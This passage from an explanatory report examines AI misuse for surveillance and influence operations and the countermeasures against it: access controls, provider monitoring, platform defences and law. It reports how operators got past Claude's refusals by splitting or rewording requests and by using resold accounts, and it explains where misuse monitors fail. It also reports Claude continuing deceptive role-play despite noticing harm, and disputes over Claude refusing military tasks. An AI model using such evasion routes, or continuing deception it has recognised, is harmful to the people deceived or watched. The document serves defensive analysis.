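Country restrictions are an imprecise way to prevent misuse. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but people working for Iranian state propaganda bodies got in by disguising their location and registering with foreign phone numbers. Ordinary Iranians can try the same thing, but a state institution can probably get foreign numbers more easily than a student can.

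Usage policies depend on the provider or the model recognising a forbidden request. Anthropic bans non-consensual surveillance and profiling. Claude refused nine of ten direct, plainly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of spying software, but it refused less consistently when the developer divided the work into smaller tasks that looked harmless.

Sometimes the instructions given to a model show no sign of misuse. A Chinese studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks in April 2026, these fake people talked to at least 25,000 users and sent about 2.36 million messages. The instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-playing app, and the deception was in what the studio told its users. Each fake person sent only about 36 messages a day, so a limit per conversation would not have helped. A limit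 per customer might have, but the studio spread its work over many throwaway accounts. Volume limits therefore need identity checks to be effective.

A cap on parallel agents mostly slows an operator down. In the earlier example of reports on 1,000 people, twenty agents would finish in about 17 hours and one agent in two weeks, for the same model cost. That delay could ruin a plan to influence a vote next Tuesday, but it would matter little to a ministry building files on its critics. Withholding web search would do more to stop agents from identifying people, but museums, students and journalists also want agents for web search.

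### Trusted access in 2026

Trusted-access programmes give vetted users abilities that a provider withholds from everyone else. They are most developed in cybersecurity, where defenders need to test their own systems with the techniques attackers use.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April it added tiers for people willing to prove that they were cybersecurity defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards. Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its abilities and the defensive work they plan to do. According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted Access for Cyber*, approval is not automatic, and reviewers consider identity,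 risk and intended use.

Individual applicants to OpenAI's trusted cyber access programme, now called Daybreak Access, must pass a government ID check. Since 1 September they have also had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members who don't comply can still use ChatGPT but lose the programme's extra abilities. The passkey makes it much harder for a thief to take over a member's account, but it doesn't address members who lied on their applications.

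Anthropic limits its Mythos models to selected partners. It found no malicious use of them in the cases it reported in September, and no attempts to copy Mythos 5, while seven Chinese labs had tried to copy its generally available models. This is encouraging but weak evidence that vetting works. Few people could use Mythos, and Anthropic found only one case of misuse, an instance of illicit copying, for Fable, which it released publicly. Better safeguards in the newer models could explain much of the low misuse.

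This approach is harder to apply to surveillance and propaganda than to hacking. A provider can withhold help with breaking into a server because few customers need it, but the Chinese religious-affairs desk mostly asked for translations and summaries, which nearly everyone needs. A provider could still require vetting for some uses, such as searching for thousands of named private individuals or holding thousands of conversations under different identities. A charity that looks for missing people could apply to run such searches, though a freelance reporter with no employer to vouch for her would probably find it harder to qualify.

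Whoever decides which users are trusted also gains power over them. In June 2026 Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, days after unveiling them, to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Indian developers lost access to both overnight, as Constantin reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Two weeks later the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to government-approved customers at the administration's request. OpenAI objected to this becoming the long-term default, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

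Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable and found only risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, also pose, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). If he is right, the restriction deprived honest users of a model while barely hindering attackers. Companies have also struggled to learn how to join the White House's "trusted partner" programme, as The Information reports in *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. Unclear rules make it hard for honest companies to qualify and allow officials to play favourites more easily.

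### A government customer with lawful aims

Identity checks don't help when the customer is a government, because its identity isn't in doubt. The provider and the government may disagree about which uses are acceptable, as Anthropic and the US Defense Department did in 2026.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security work but still banned the use of Claude for "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that language, and it refused. In March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered staff to remove it within 180 days.

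The department's case was partly practical. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks government users wanted done, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way. A commander can't easily plan around a tool that may refuse a task halfway through. There is also a democratic argument, because voters can remove a president who balances privacy and security badly but can't remove a company's executives. Anthropic replied that the department was punishing it for speaking about AI safety and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

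The courts have split. On 27 August, federal judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on a parallel designation, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). The department could stop buying Claude but could not use other powers to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

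On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion 2–1 under a 2018 procurement law. The majority found that the department had acted over a contract term, not over Anthropic's views on regulation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the law as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product or extract data, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would grant the request.

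Whatever the courts decide about procurement, "any lawful use" is a weak limit on surveillance by agents. Suppose the law lets an agency buy phone-location records without a warrant. If analysts had to read the records themselves, the agency could follow perhaps a few hundred people. With agents, it could follow everyone in the data without breaking any law. The limit would also vary by country. Mali's interception system was designed to avoid a court order that Malian law requires, so a lawful-use clause would have ruled it out. But the Chinese police who monitored petitioners may well have been acting within Chinese law.

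Anthropic's terms also had a gap, because the surveillance ban described in the opinion protected only Americans. One provider's refusal doesn't stop a government that can go to another. By September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to its chief technology officer. A presidential memo in June also barred suppliers from disabling or degrading, without prior approval, a model that US forces depend on. A provider therefore has most of its influence before it signs a contract. Anthropic's refusal did, however, make the disagreement public.

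### A security firm that wants fake accounts

A reviewer can confirm the identity of a security firm that says it builds fake accounts for defensive research, but not what the firm will do. IntelEye, which gave this explanation, used an open-weight model and so needed no provider's approval. If it had applied to a trusted-access programme, a reviewer could probably have confirmed its identity, and its stated aim of improving the detection of fake accounts is respectable.

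A reviewer would learn more from the design of the test than from its aim. Researchers can run fake accounts on a closed copy of a platform, or on a real platform that has agreed to the test. A firm that insists on using live accounts before an election, without telling the platform, should not get approval even if it is sincere, because the people it deceives haven't agreed to take part. A provider could also require a maximum number of accounts, an end date, and disclosure of any clients. Telling the platform would make a sincere firm's test somewhat less realistic, because the platform may watch for it.

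The makers of the Malaysian election platform also claimed a defensive purpose and sought a contract with the country's communications regulator, which would have looked reassuring on an application form. But Anthropic saw a request on the platform for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account, which no study of detection would need. A provider is unlikely to learn about such a request until after it has granted access.

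### Stolen and resold access

Checks on customers don't work on someone who uses another customer's access. Anthropic describes resellers who open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, or obtain stolen access keys, and sell access to Claude to people Anthropic would turn away. The Chinese technology company Alibaba had nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in one pool. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its work to a second pool.

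End users may not know which model they are using. The Chinese company Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's. One customer, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data about a single person, collected from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. Even a perfect identity check on Anthropic's own customers could only have stopped Moonshot and would not have identified this user.

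Operators who buy resold access can lose it whenever the provider finds the accounts, and resellers often keep customers' conversations and sell them to labs that train models. The risk of exposing its list of targets might deter a secret police force from using resellers, but many operators evidently accept the risk.

Resale also weakens the protection that Shevlane hoped to get from not letting users download models. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's answers to help train its Qwen models, and its research found that copying a model can transfer dangerous abilities without the safeguards. Some Qwen models are open-weight, so some of the abilities a provider keeps behind its service can end up on anyone's computer.

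### Open-weight models and bans that come too late

These controls don't apply to open-weight models that operators run themselves. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that appeared to use generative AI to mine social media profiles and write content for influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Its tools included an open model from DeepSeek. Withholding a better model from such a company would hinder it only if its work required one.

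Open models can perform almost as well as hosted ones at reading posts and writing profiles. AutoProfiler did nearly as well with the open-weight model Llama-3 as with GPT-4. The gap may matter more for building complex systems. The consultant behind Mali's Lakana 360 used Claude to build the system, but it runs without Claude. Access control might therefore hinder people who build surveillance systems more than people who run them.

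The timing of a ban matters. Anthropic banned the consultant too late to stop the system. The weapons group in Yemen had likewise built an offline simulation toolkit that no longer needed Claude. The surveillance platform linked to S2T was still a pilot when Anthropic closed the account, so that ban probably did more good.

The case for open weights is strong, partly because they help people threatened by surveillance. A newspaper can analyse leaked files on its own machines without showing them to a provider or to a government that could demand the provider's records. Customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek, by contrast, had private information sent to Claude without their knowledge. People who download a model also can't lose it overnight, the way the Indian developers lost access to theirs. Researchers can examine open models closely and repeat each other's experiments. If only a few companies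 and governments controlled capable models, ordinary people would have less protection against surveillance by any of them.

The main argument against releasing weights is that a developer can't take them back if the model turns out to be dangerous. This is a good reason to test a new model carefully before release, and perhaps to delay one that would give malicious operators a large new ability. The argument is weak for a model that is no better than those already available, because withholding it would deprive honest users and leave malicious operators with much the same tools.

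### Is it worth raising the cost?

Access control can be worthwhile even if determined operators get round it. In the example of reports on individuals, agents became cheaper than manual research above about 36 targets. If controls force the operator to spend another $5,000 on resold access and replacement accounts, the threshold rises to about 72 targets, so some smaller operators no longer save money by using agents. An operator with 1,000 targets would pay $21,333, which is still 86% less than manual research would cost, so controls of this kind hardly affect a large state office.

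Identity checks may do more to deter private individuals than governments. A man who wants to find his former wife's secret account would have to show his passport to a company whose records could later be used to convict him. He also has less reason than a government to set up his own model, though that is getting easier.

This deterrence takes up honest users' time. Suppose a provider has a million customers, 100 of whom are malicious, and a ten-minute identity check stops half of those 100. Checking everyone takes about 167,000 hours, or more than 3,300 hours for each malicious customer stopped. If the provider checks only the 10,000 heaviest users, and half of the malicious customers are among them, the time falls to about 67 hours for each one stopped.

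This favours light checks for most people and strict ones for those who want heavy use or unusually dangerous abilities. But the man looking for his former wife needs only one search, so a check on heavy users would miss him. Usage policies and the model's refusals would have to stop him, and they work only if his request reveals his purpose.

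## Monitoring use to detect misuse

Sign-up checks rarely stop an operator whose requests look ordinary, so providers also examine what customers do once they have access. This monitoring has exposed operations, some at an early stage. But it has to find the few malicious operators among a huge number of honest users, and nobody outside the companies knows how many it misses. It also means companies search their customers' conversations.

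### From alert to ban

A provider that hosts a model can see the instructions and files customers send, the model's answers, and account details such as email addresses and payment cards. It usually can't see what happens to an answer afterwards, and it sees nothing if the operator runs an open-weight model privately.

AI companies first check for misuse with software. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, versions of Claude that each check ongoing conversations for one type of violation. If a classifier flags possible spam, the system can add instructions that change how Claude responds or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it from responding. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) also lists classifiers, along with blocklists and models that reason about what a user is doing.

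Classifiers that judge one exchange at a time miss harm that builds up over many exchanges. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. In their system at Anthropic, a model first summarizes each exchange, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and reports on the overall pattern. The report cites particular exchanges, which a human reviewer can check along with a random sample of others.

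The summarising model also looks for harms that its instructions don't specifically cover. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

Another Anthropic tool, Clio, groups conversations from many users by topic. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) compares this to how Google tracks search trends, and reports that Clio can also reveal new malicious users.

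Human investigators then try to work out who is behind the activity and which accounts belong together. In two of the three Chinese "stability maintenance" cases, for instance, Anthropic found that the accounts had connected through the same commercial server. Investigators also compare an account's activity with typical use and with outside evidence, such as industry reports and posts on hacker forums.

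If investigators confirm misuse, the provider can warn the user, limit the account or close it. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says users can appeal. OpenAI also tries to ban the same person's other accounts, and it notifies the police if a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* adds two steps: improving the classifiers with what investigators learned, and sharing findings with governments and other companies. The findings include web domains, account names and other indicators that help others look for the same operator.

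### Linking activity to a user

If a provider's records show that its agents searched for 50,000 private individuals in one day, the searches could have come from 50,000 users each looking for an old classmate, or from one operator building a file on each person. The provider can only tell which if its records link each search to a user.

One operator may also have many accounts. The Bangladeshi fake-news operator used 29 accounts to produce about 100 batches of stories, an average of three or four each. No single account needed to look very busy, even though the 29 together were clearly mass-producing stories.

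Linking is harder when a business builds an app on top of a model, because the provider may see only the business. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* suggests that such businesses give each user an ID and store it with every request. They can also pass the IDs to Anthropic as hashed codes, which stay the same for each user but don't reveal the user's name. This lets Anthropic pinpoint one abusive user without cutting off the whole app. The method relies on the business being honest, so it would not have helped with Moonshot, which was secretly forwarding its customers' requests.

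### Why agent teams are harder to monitor

When one person asks a chatbot to help deceive a councillor, the purpose and the request are in the same conversation, but an agent team can separate them. In the quarry example, one agent summarises council minutes, another collects a councillor's public posts, and a third drafts a friendly letter about jobs for hauliers. A local newspaper or a residents' group might make any of these requests. The purpose becomes clear only when someone sees that all three tasks are for the same client and that the letter has a false signature.

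Using AI to identify people is also hard to detect. Lermen and colleagues warn that each step of their method looks like normal use. They expect monitoring to help, but not to catch this misuse reliably.

Much of the work in a real influence operation is also dull. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who had ChatGPT extract usernames, remove links and format data for spreadsheets. They also had it edit their work reports, which stated that they wanted to build persistent, credible accounts. An investigator who hadn't seen those work reports would have learned little from the spreadsheet requests.

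A provider may also see only part of an operation. The Chinese studio behind the fake dating profiles used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies to its human workers, and a third model for images. One provider cannot reconstruct a conversation that took place on another's service, though providers can share what they find.

The number of requests is a poor indicator of a customer's purpose. A museum's agents may search as much as a secret police force's, and heavy parallel use will become less unusual as more honest customers use agent teams.

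But teams also repeat themselves, which helps investigators. The operator linked to the United Arab Emirates stored its mission in a file that gave Claude the same instructions in hundreds of sessions. The French agency required the same output format for every article. These operators repeatedly sent the provider a written version of the shared goal, which human staff would simply have remembered.

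### When most alerts are false

Even an excellent detector raises mostly false alerts if misuse is rare. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts and 1,000 of them are misused. Its software flags 99% of the misused accounts and only 0.1% of the honest ones. That gives 990 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones, so only about 1% of the flagged accounts are misused. Banning them all would shut out about 100 honest customers for every misused account closed.

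For nine in ten bans to be correct, later stages of review have to clear about 99.9% of the honest accounts while keeping most of the misused ones flagged. The table shows one way to do this. A model that summarises each flagged account's activity clears 99% of the honest accounts, and human reviewers clear 90% of those that remain. Each stage also wrongly clears 5% of the misused accounts.

| Stage | Misused accounts remaining | Honest accounts remaining | Share misused |
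| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before monitoring | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| After automatic alerts | 990 | 100,000 | 1% |
| After summaries | 941 | 1,000 | 48% |
| After human review | 893 | 100 | 90% |

The summaries also save labour. At half an hour per account, reviewing every alert by hand would take about 50,500 hours, while reviewing only the accounts left after the summaries would take about 970. The provider would still ban about 100 honest customers, so customers need a way to appeal.

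Later stages of review help only if they use information the first classifier didn't have. A classifier may mistake a journalist tracing the owner of a shell company for a stalker, and a second model that reads the same conversation will probably make the same mistake. A reviewer would learn much more from her other conversations, which might include drafts of the article and questions about libel law.

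The example counts alerts per account, but classifiers usually judge individual exchanges. If an honest customer has 100 exchanges, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alert, the chance of at least one false alert is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Across 100 million such customers, about 9.5 million would be flagged at least once. A provider therefore can't ban an account over a single alert, except perhaps for the most dangerous requests.

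The assumed 99% detection rate is also generous. If the software flagged only half of the misused accounts, nobody would review the other half, so the later stages could not catch them.

### How the safeguards performed

In Anthropic's September 2026 cases, refusals, monitoring and bans worked unevenly. Claude often refused the most openly harmful request but helped with something close to it. It refused to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants when the aim was to get the security forces to act against them. The operator then got it to attribute the claims to anonymous sources. Claude also refused some work on a dossier for the Malaysian election platform after recognising it as political defamation, but the platform's makers negotiated milder wording and continued. Such refusals still have some value, because a person named as a militant on the radio could be arrested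 or killed.

In one of the three "stability maintenance" cases, the police academy student got past a refusal by rewording the request. In another, Claude complied over many sessions without any safeguard intervening. Anthropic doesn't specify which case this was, but the other two operators both produced daily reports, so the safeguards had plenty of repetition to detect. This is more worrying than a single bad answer because it suggests that nobody was connecting the sessions.

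In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled from the dating apps, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. In some of these, users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress. Anthropic could have monitored Claude's reasoning for such warnings.

The platform linked to S2T had prepared more than 255 fake social media accounts, and Anthropic believes it banned the operator before anyone had used them. Other bans came late, as with Mali's surveillance system and Dark Clark.

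Bans and refusals don't always stop the activity they target. After Anthropic banned a reseller platform that served virologists in May 2026, its operator regained access within days. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. Monitoring let OpenAI learn about the campaign and find matching activity online.

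### The Kenyan tip

After OpenAI reported that repeat offenders were active on its platform, Anthropic looked for coordinated fake political activity in Kenya and found the account used for the tweet-writing operation.

The operator had told Claude in plain words to make the tweets look like spontaneous public comment instead of a campaign, so the misuse wasn't hidden in harmless-looking fragments. The tip led to the investigation, though Anthropic doesn't say whether its classifiers had already flagged the account. The case is good evidence for sharing information between companies, and a reason to doubt that automatic detection catches even fairly obvious misuse.

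Of the nine influence operations in the report, Anthropic says it found two through outside tips, two through internal detections, and five through its investigations. These categories may overlap, since an automatic alert could have started an investigation. Still, people seem to find many of the operations. In an earlier report, Anthropic described its investigators as a safety net for harms that its standard detection had missed.

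### Why successes give no detection rate

OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024 and by October 2025 had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. That count is weak evidence of how well its monitoring works, because it doesn't include the networks that went undetected. Finding 40 networks would be a detection rate of 80% if 50 existed, but only 1% if 4,000 did. A rising count could mean either better detection or more misuse.

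The networks that providers find may also be unusually careless. Staff at Iranian propaganda bodies hid their location from Anthropic but repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversation. In a few cases, workers at a Cambodian scam operation asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Threat reports probably underrepresent more discreet operators.

Sumers and colleagues report that human raters judged 96% of the system's summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an exchange was harmful. These figures measure how faithful the summaries were to the exchanges, not how much misuse the system found.

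A provider could estimate its detection rate in two ways. It could have testers imitate operators and count how many get caught, though this only covers the kinds of misuse the testers think of. It could also have two teams search separately and compare their results. If one team finds 40 operations, the other finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 40 × 30 / 12, or 100. Together, the teams would have found 58 of the estimated 100. The estimate is too low if both teams miss the same careful operators, and the method doesn't work if the teams exchange tips. Even so, a rough estimate would be more informative than another list of detected operations.

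### Is monitoring itself surveillance?

The privacy objection is that a company searching everyone's conversations for signs of surveillance is conducting surveillance itself. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and legal trouble, and a dissident may use one to draft an appeal. Even a well-meant search takes in innocent people. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

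The comparison with the Chinese police is partly unfair, because customers can read the provider's rules and use another service, and the provider mostly wants to enforce those rules. But a government could demand whatever data the provider keeps, and a rogue employee could copy it, so the objection is strongest against large stores of readable conversations that many people can open.

Aggregation lets a provider look for misuse while reading fewer people's conversations. A tool like Clio can report that requests to profile activists are increasing without showing an analyst who made them. To ban anyone, though, an investigator still has to connect the pattern to an account and read some of its conversations. Summaries aren't anonymous, which is why Anthropic restricts access to them as tightly as to the original text.

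Limits on how long providers keep data are another partial answer. lebovic's discussion thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* quotes Anthropic's rule that it will keep all traffic on the two models for 30 days. Anthropic promised to log human access to the data and not to train models on it. One commenter objected that Anthropic promised deletion after 30 days only in "almost all cases", and that a coding agent's data can include a company's entire codebase.

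Businesses also objected because they found it difficult to use the models with sensitive information, according to Willing (2026) in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. In September Anthropic announced a system that combines automated monitoring with stronger privacy, a month after OpenAI announced one that would check for misuse without keeping prompts and answers. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company will introduce its system in phases from autumn 2026, and customers will be able to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

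Short data retention makes slow misuse harder to detect. If an operator investigates one critic a week, a 30-day record contains only four or five searches, which look much less suspicious than six months of searches would. Detection is harder still when the provider keeps no data. The platform for virologists used a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider kept no copy of what customers sent, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through that service after the ban.

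Storage under the customer's control should suit a hospital that worries about one dishonest employee, because the hospital has a reason to investigate. It is less reassuring when the customer is a surveillance company, because although automated monitoring could still raise an alert, Anthropic's investigators might need the company's cooperation to see the evidence even when the company is the suspect. A sensible compromise would be to offer such storage only to customers whose identity and business the provider has checked.

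### Companies as judges

Monitoring also gives companies the power to decide what counts as misuse. In *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story published by WDBO, Cornell University computer scientist John Thickstun says it is uncomfortable for companies like Anthropic and OpenAI to make "value judgments at societal scale without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight".

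Some of these judgements are public accusations. Anthropic named the French advertising agency and linked another operation to United Arab Emirates officials, based on account records that outsiders can't inspect. In its biological cases, Anthropic made a careful decision, on its own, to withhold the names of researchers and institutions. It did not claim that they intended harm, and it thought that naming them could expose them to harm.

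The companies can reply that somebody has to act, and that knowingly leaving a secret police force's account open would also be a value judgement. They are right about the clearest cases. Other cases are harder, such as an exiled opposition movement that deceives people to weaken a repressive government. Reasonable people disagree about how much deception such a movement may use, and a company's terms of service don't settle the question.

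Appeals help customers who lose their accounts, but OpenAI reviews appeals against its own decisions. Outside auditors could check a random sample of bans for mistakes, compare public accusations with the evidence, and test whether staff open conversations without good reason. They could also examine a sample of accounts that nobody flagged, which would help estimate the detection rate but would intrude on more innocent people.

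Audits can show whether a company follows its rules, but not whether the rules are right. Elected lawmakers have a better claim to decide what the rules should be, at least in democracies. But a government may also be the operator, and officials in Mali would probably not have written a rule against their own surveillance system.

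## Measures by data holders, platforms and lawmakers

No provider can ban an operator who runs a downloaded model on private machines. That operator still needs information about people, believable accounts and an audience, and has to avoid punishment. Websites, platforms and lawmakers can make all of this harder, whatever model the operator uses. Lermen et al. and Schroeder et al. proposed several ways to do so but tested none, so the case for these measures rests mostly on reasoning about cost.

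### Making data harder to collect

Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit how fast anyone can request user data, detect automated visitors and restrict bulk downloads. These limits work best against operators who want data on a whole population. If Hacker News let each account view 1,000 profiles a day, one account would need 89 days to copy the roughly 89,000 profiles the researchers searched. An operator with 100 fake accounts could do it in a day, so the limits work only if accounts are hard to get. They barely affect a stalker who wants to read one person's posts, or an agent that reads a few pages on each of many sites.

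Organisations usually remove names before publishing data, but this may not prevent people from being identified. Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. Of 33 scientists who had described their past research, the agent named nine correctly and two wrongly, judging by the researchers' manual checks. Earlier work on anonymised tables concluded that the only dependable protection was not to release them. Lermen and colleagues think free text may need similar caution, though they acknowledge that such text makes online communities worthwhile. A language model can also rewrite text to remove identifying clues, but some tend to remain.

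Limits on data also hurt the researchers who look for fake accounts, because they need the same bulk data as operators. Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists used to track how posts spread. States can pay for data or scrape it against a site's rules, which universities often can't do. A better approach is to restrict bulk access but open it to vetted researchers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give such researchers access. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under that law, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

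An operator can avoid websites' limits by buying from data brokers, companies that trade in personal records such as addresses and phone locations. California residents can use a single request to tell all registered brokers to delete their records, and brokers have had to process these requests since August 2026. The system doesn't help people who don't know about it. A 2024 US federal law bars brokers from supplying Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. Neither law bans sales to US police.

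### Making fake accounts expensive

A proof-of-personhood credential lets someone show a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. An issuer first checks, perhaps face to face, that the applicant exists and doesn't already have a credential. The issuer then provides a cryptographic key, which the person's phone uses to create a different pseudonym for each site. A site can confirm that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential and that its holder has no other account there. The site doesn't receive the holder's name, and two sites can't compare pseudonyms to find a shared user.

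The quarry firm's forty accounts would then need forty people's credentials. If people rented theirs out for $20 a month, the firm would pay $800 a month, which it could easily afford. At that rate, credentials for the roughly 1,000 accounts IntelEye says it ran would cost $20,000 a month. Requiring credentials would therefore hinder large networks more than a small group of fake accounts in a village group chat. It also wouldn't stop real supporters from posting what an AI wrote for them.

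Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger identity signals among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation harder. But they warn that millions of people online lack identification, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that thieves can hijack verified accounts. Identity checks can also endanger activists. In their later paper on Africa, they cite evidence from Egypt, where opponents of the regime used accounts without personal information and deleted posts calling for mobilisation. They recommend verified but pseudonymous accounts, with strong legal protection against unmasking.

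Cryptography can hide a critic's name from a platform, but a government that issues the credentials can still refuse to give the critic one. If every platform requires a credential, that critic can't speak on any of them. Having several independent issuers would reduce this danger but might let one person collect several credentials. Making credentials optional would protect people who can't get one, but operators of agent teams could also go without them.

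A small subscription fee would be simpler, but at $1 per account, the firm would pay only $40 a month for its forty accounts. Payment is also weak evidence of who runs an account. The Commission fined X partly for selling blue "verified" checkmarks without meaningfully checking buyers' identities.

### Detecting accounts that act together

Platforms can also look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. Suppose 1,000 links about local politics circulate in a week, and two accounts each share 20 of them. If both chose at random, they would have 0.4 links in common on average, and the chance of ten or more would be about one in eight trillion. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so chance alone would rarely produce even one such pair. Platforms can use this method without judging whether the links are true.

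But real people don't choose links at random. If a union sends 300 nurses a list of articles about a hospital closure, they may all share the same ten within an hour. A platform that relied on the calculation would wrongly accuse them of being fake. An improbable pattern is therefore a good reason to investigate accounts, but not enough reason to ban them. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated behaviour, and to have a process for correcting mistakes. With personhood credentials, the nurses could show that they are 300 different people without giving their names.

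Operators will also adapt. Agents can vary their wording and timing, and Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements. Hiding coordination can make it less effective, though. The campaigners in Orlando and colleagues' simulation mostly re-shared each other's posts. An operator could tell its agents to re-share strangers' posts more often, but they would then do less to promote one another.

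Schroeder and colleagues propose testing detectors on simulated swarms. These tests can show what a detector misses, but only for tactics the simulation includes. They also propose optional "AI shields" that label posts likely to come from a swarm and let users hide them. If a shield learns from users' reports, a swarm could abuse it by reporting its opponents.

Platforms may be reluctant to search thoroughly for fake accounts, because these accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. Schroeder and colleagues therefore favour mandatory detection with public audits, and suggest removing platforms that don't comply from advertising markets or app stores. They acknowledge the risk that a government could use such rules to punish platforms it dislikes.

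### Showing where content comes from

Content provenance means attaching evidence of origin to a file. A ministry can sign its documents cryptographically, so a reporter can check whether a supposed ministry letter is real. This works whatever model a forger uses, because the forger doesn't have the ministry's key. It is less useful for alleged leaks, since a photograph of a printed page has no signature whether or not the page is authentic.

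AI companies can also mark what their models produce. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* reports that Anthropic set out in August 2026 how it will mark Claude's text (Uuk, 2026). Marks help with hosted models, but an operator who runs an open-weight model can usually switch the marking off. A mark also shows only that AI made something, not who is behind it, so an honest charity's AI-translated leaflet would carry one too.

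### Making paid reach less profitable

Private firms sell everything from fake likes to complete influence campaigns, often very cheaply. Schroeder and colleagues propose denying advertising revenue to content that swarms spread, discounting fake engagement when ranking posts, and publishing audited figures on bot traffic. They want the rules to cover political parties, officeholders and their contractors, who are often major sources of manipulation.

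A US rule in force since October 2024 bans buying or selling fake followers and views, but only if the buyer knows or should know they are fake and uses them to exaggerate its influence for a commercial purpose. The million artificial views requested for Malaysia's prime minister would probably fall outside such a rule because their purpose was political. Limits on paid reach also would not reduce the reach of a state broadcaster that already has an audience.

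### The proposed observatory

Outsiders often can't check claims about influence operations, such as the anonymous officials' account of what IntelEye did. Schroeder and colleagues propose to address this with an AI Influence Observatory, a network of academic groups, non-governmental organisations and multilateral institutions that would agree on common standards of evidence. Platforms and others would supply narrowly defined data in a form that protects privacy, and vetted researchers would analyse it in secure environments. Journalists and whistleblowers would add evidence that platforms don't have. An impartial body would investigate severe cross-border incidents and publish reports, which regulators could use to support fines or sanctions.

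The proposal's main uncertainty is who would run the observatory. The article describes a distributed network, but its closing paragraph calls on governments to launch it. A government that controls such a body could label its critics a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues' paper on Africa describes how Ethiopia's government has adopted the language of fact-checking in its messaging, and how Uganda blocked social media in 2021 after a platform removed accounts linked to the government. The paper still recommends early-warning networks through regional bodies such as the African Union and the West African bloc ECOWAS, which Mali, one of the paper's two case studies, left in 2025.

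Another proposal, to have defensive agents post labelled corrections to a detected campaign, carries an even greater risk of state control of speech. The *Science* article calls it perhaps the most perilous countermeasure and would allow it only under independent oversight, with public criteria for what counts as manipulation.

### What EU law requires

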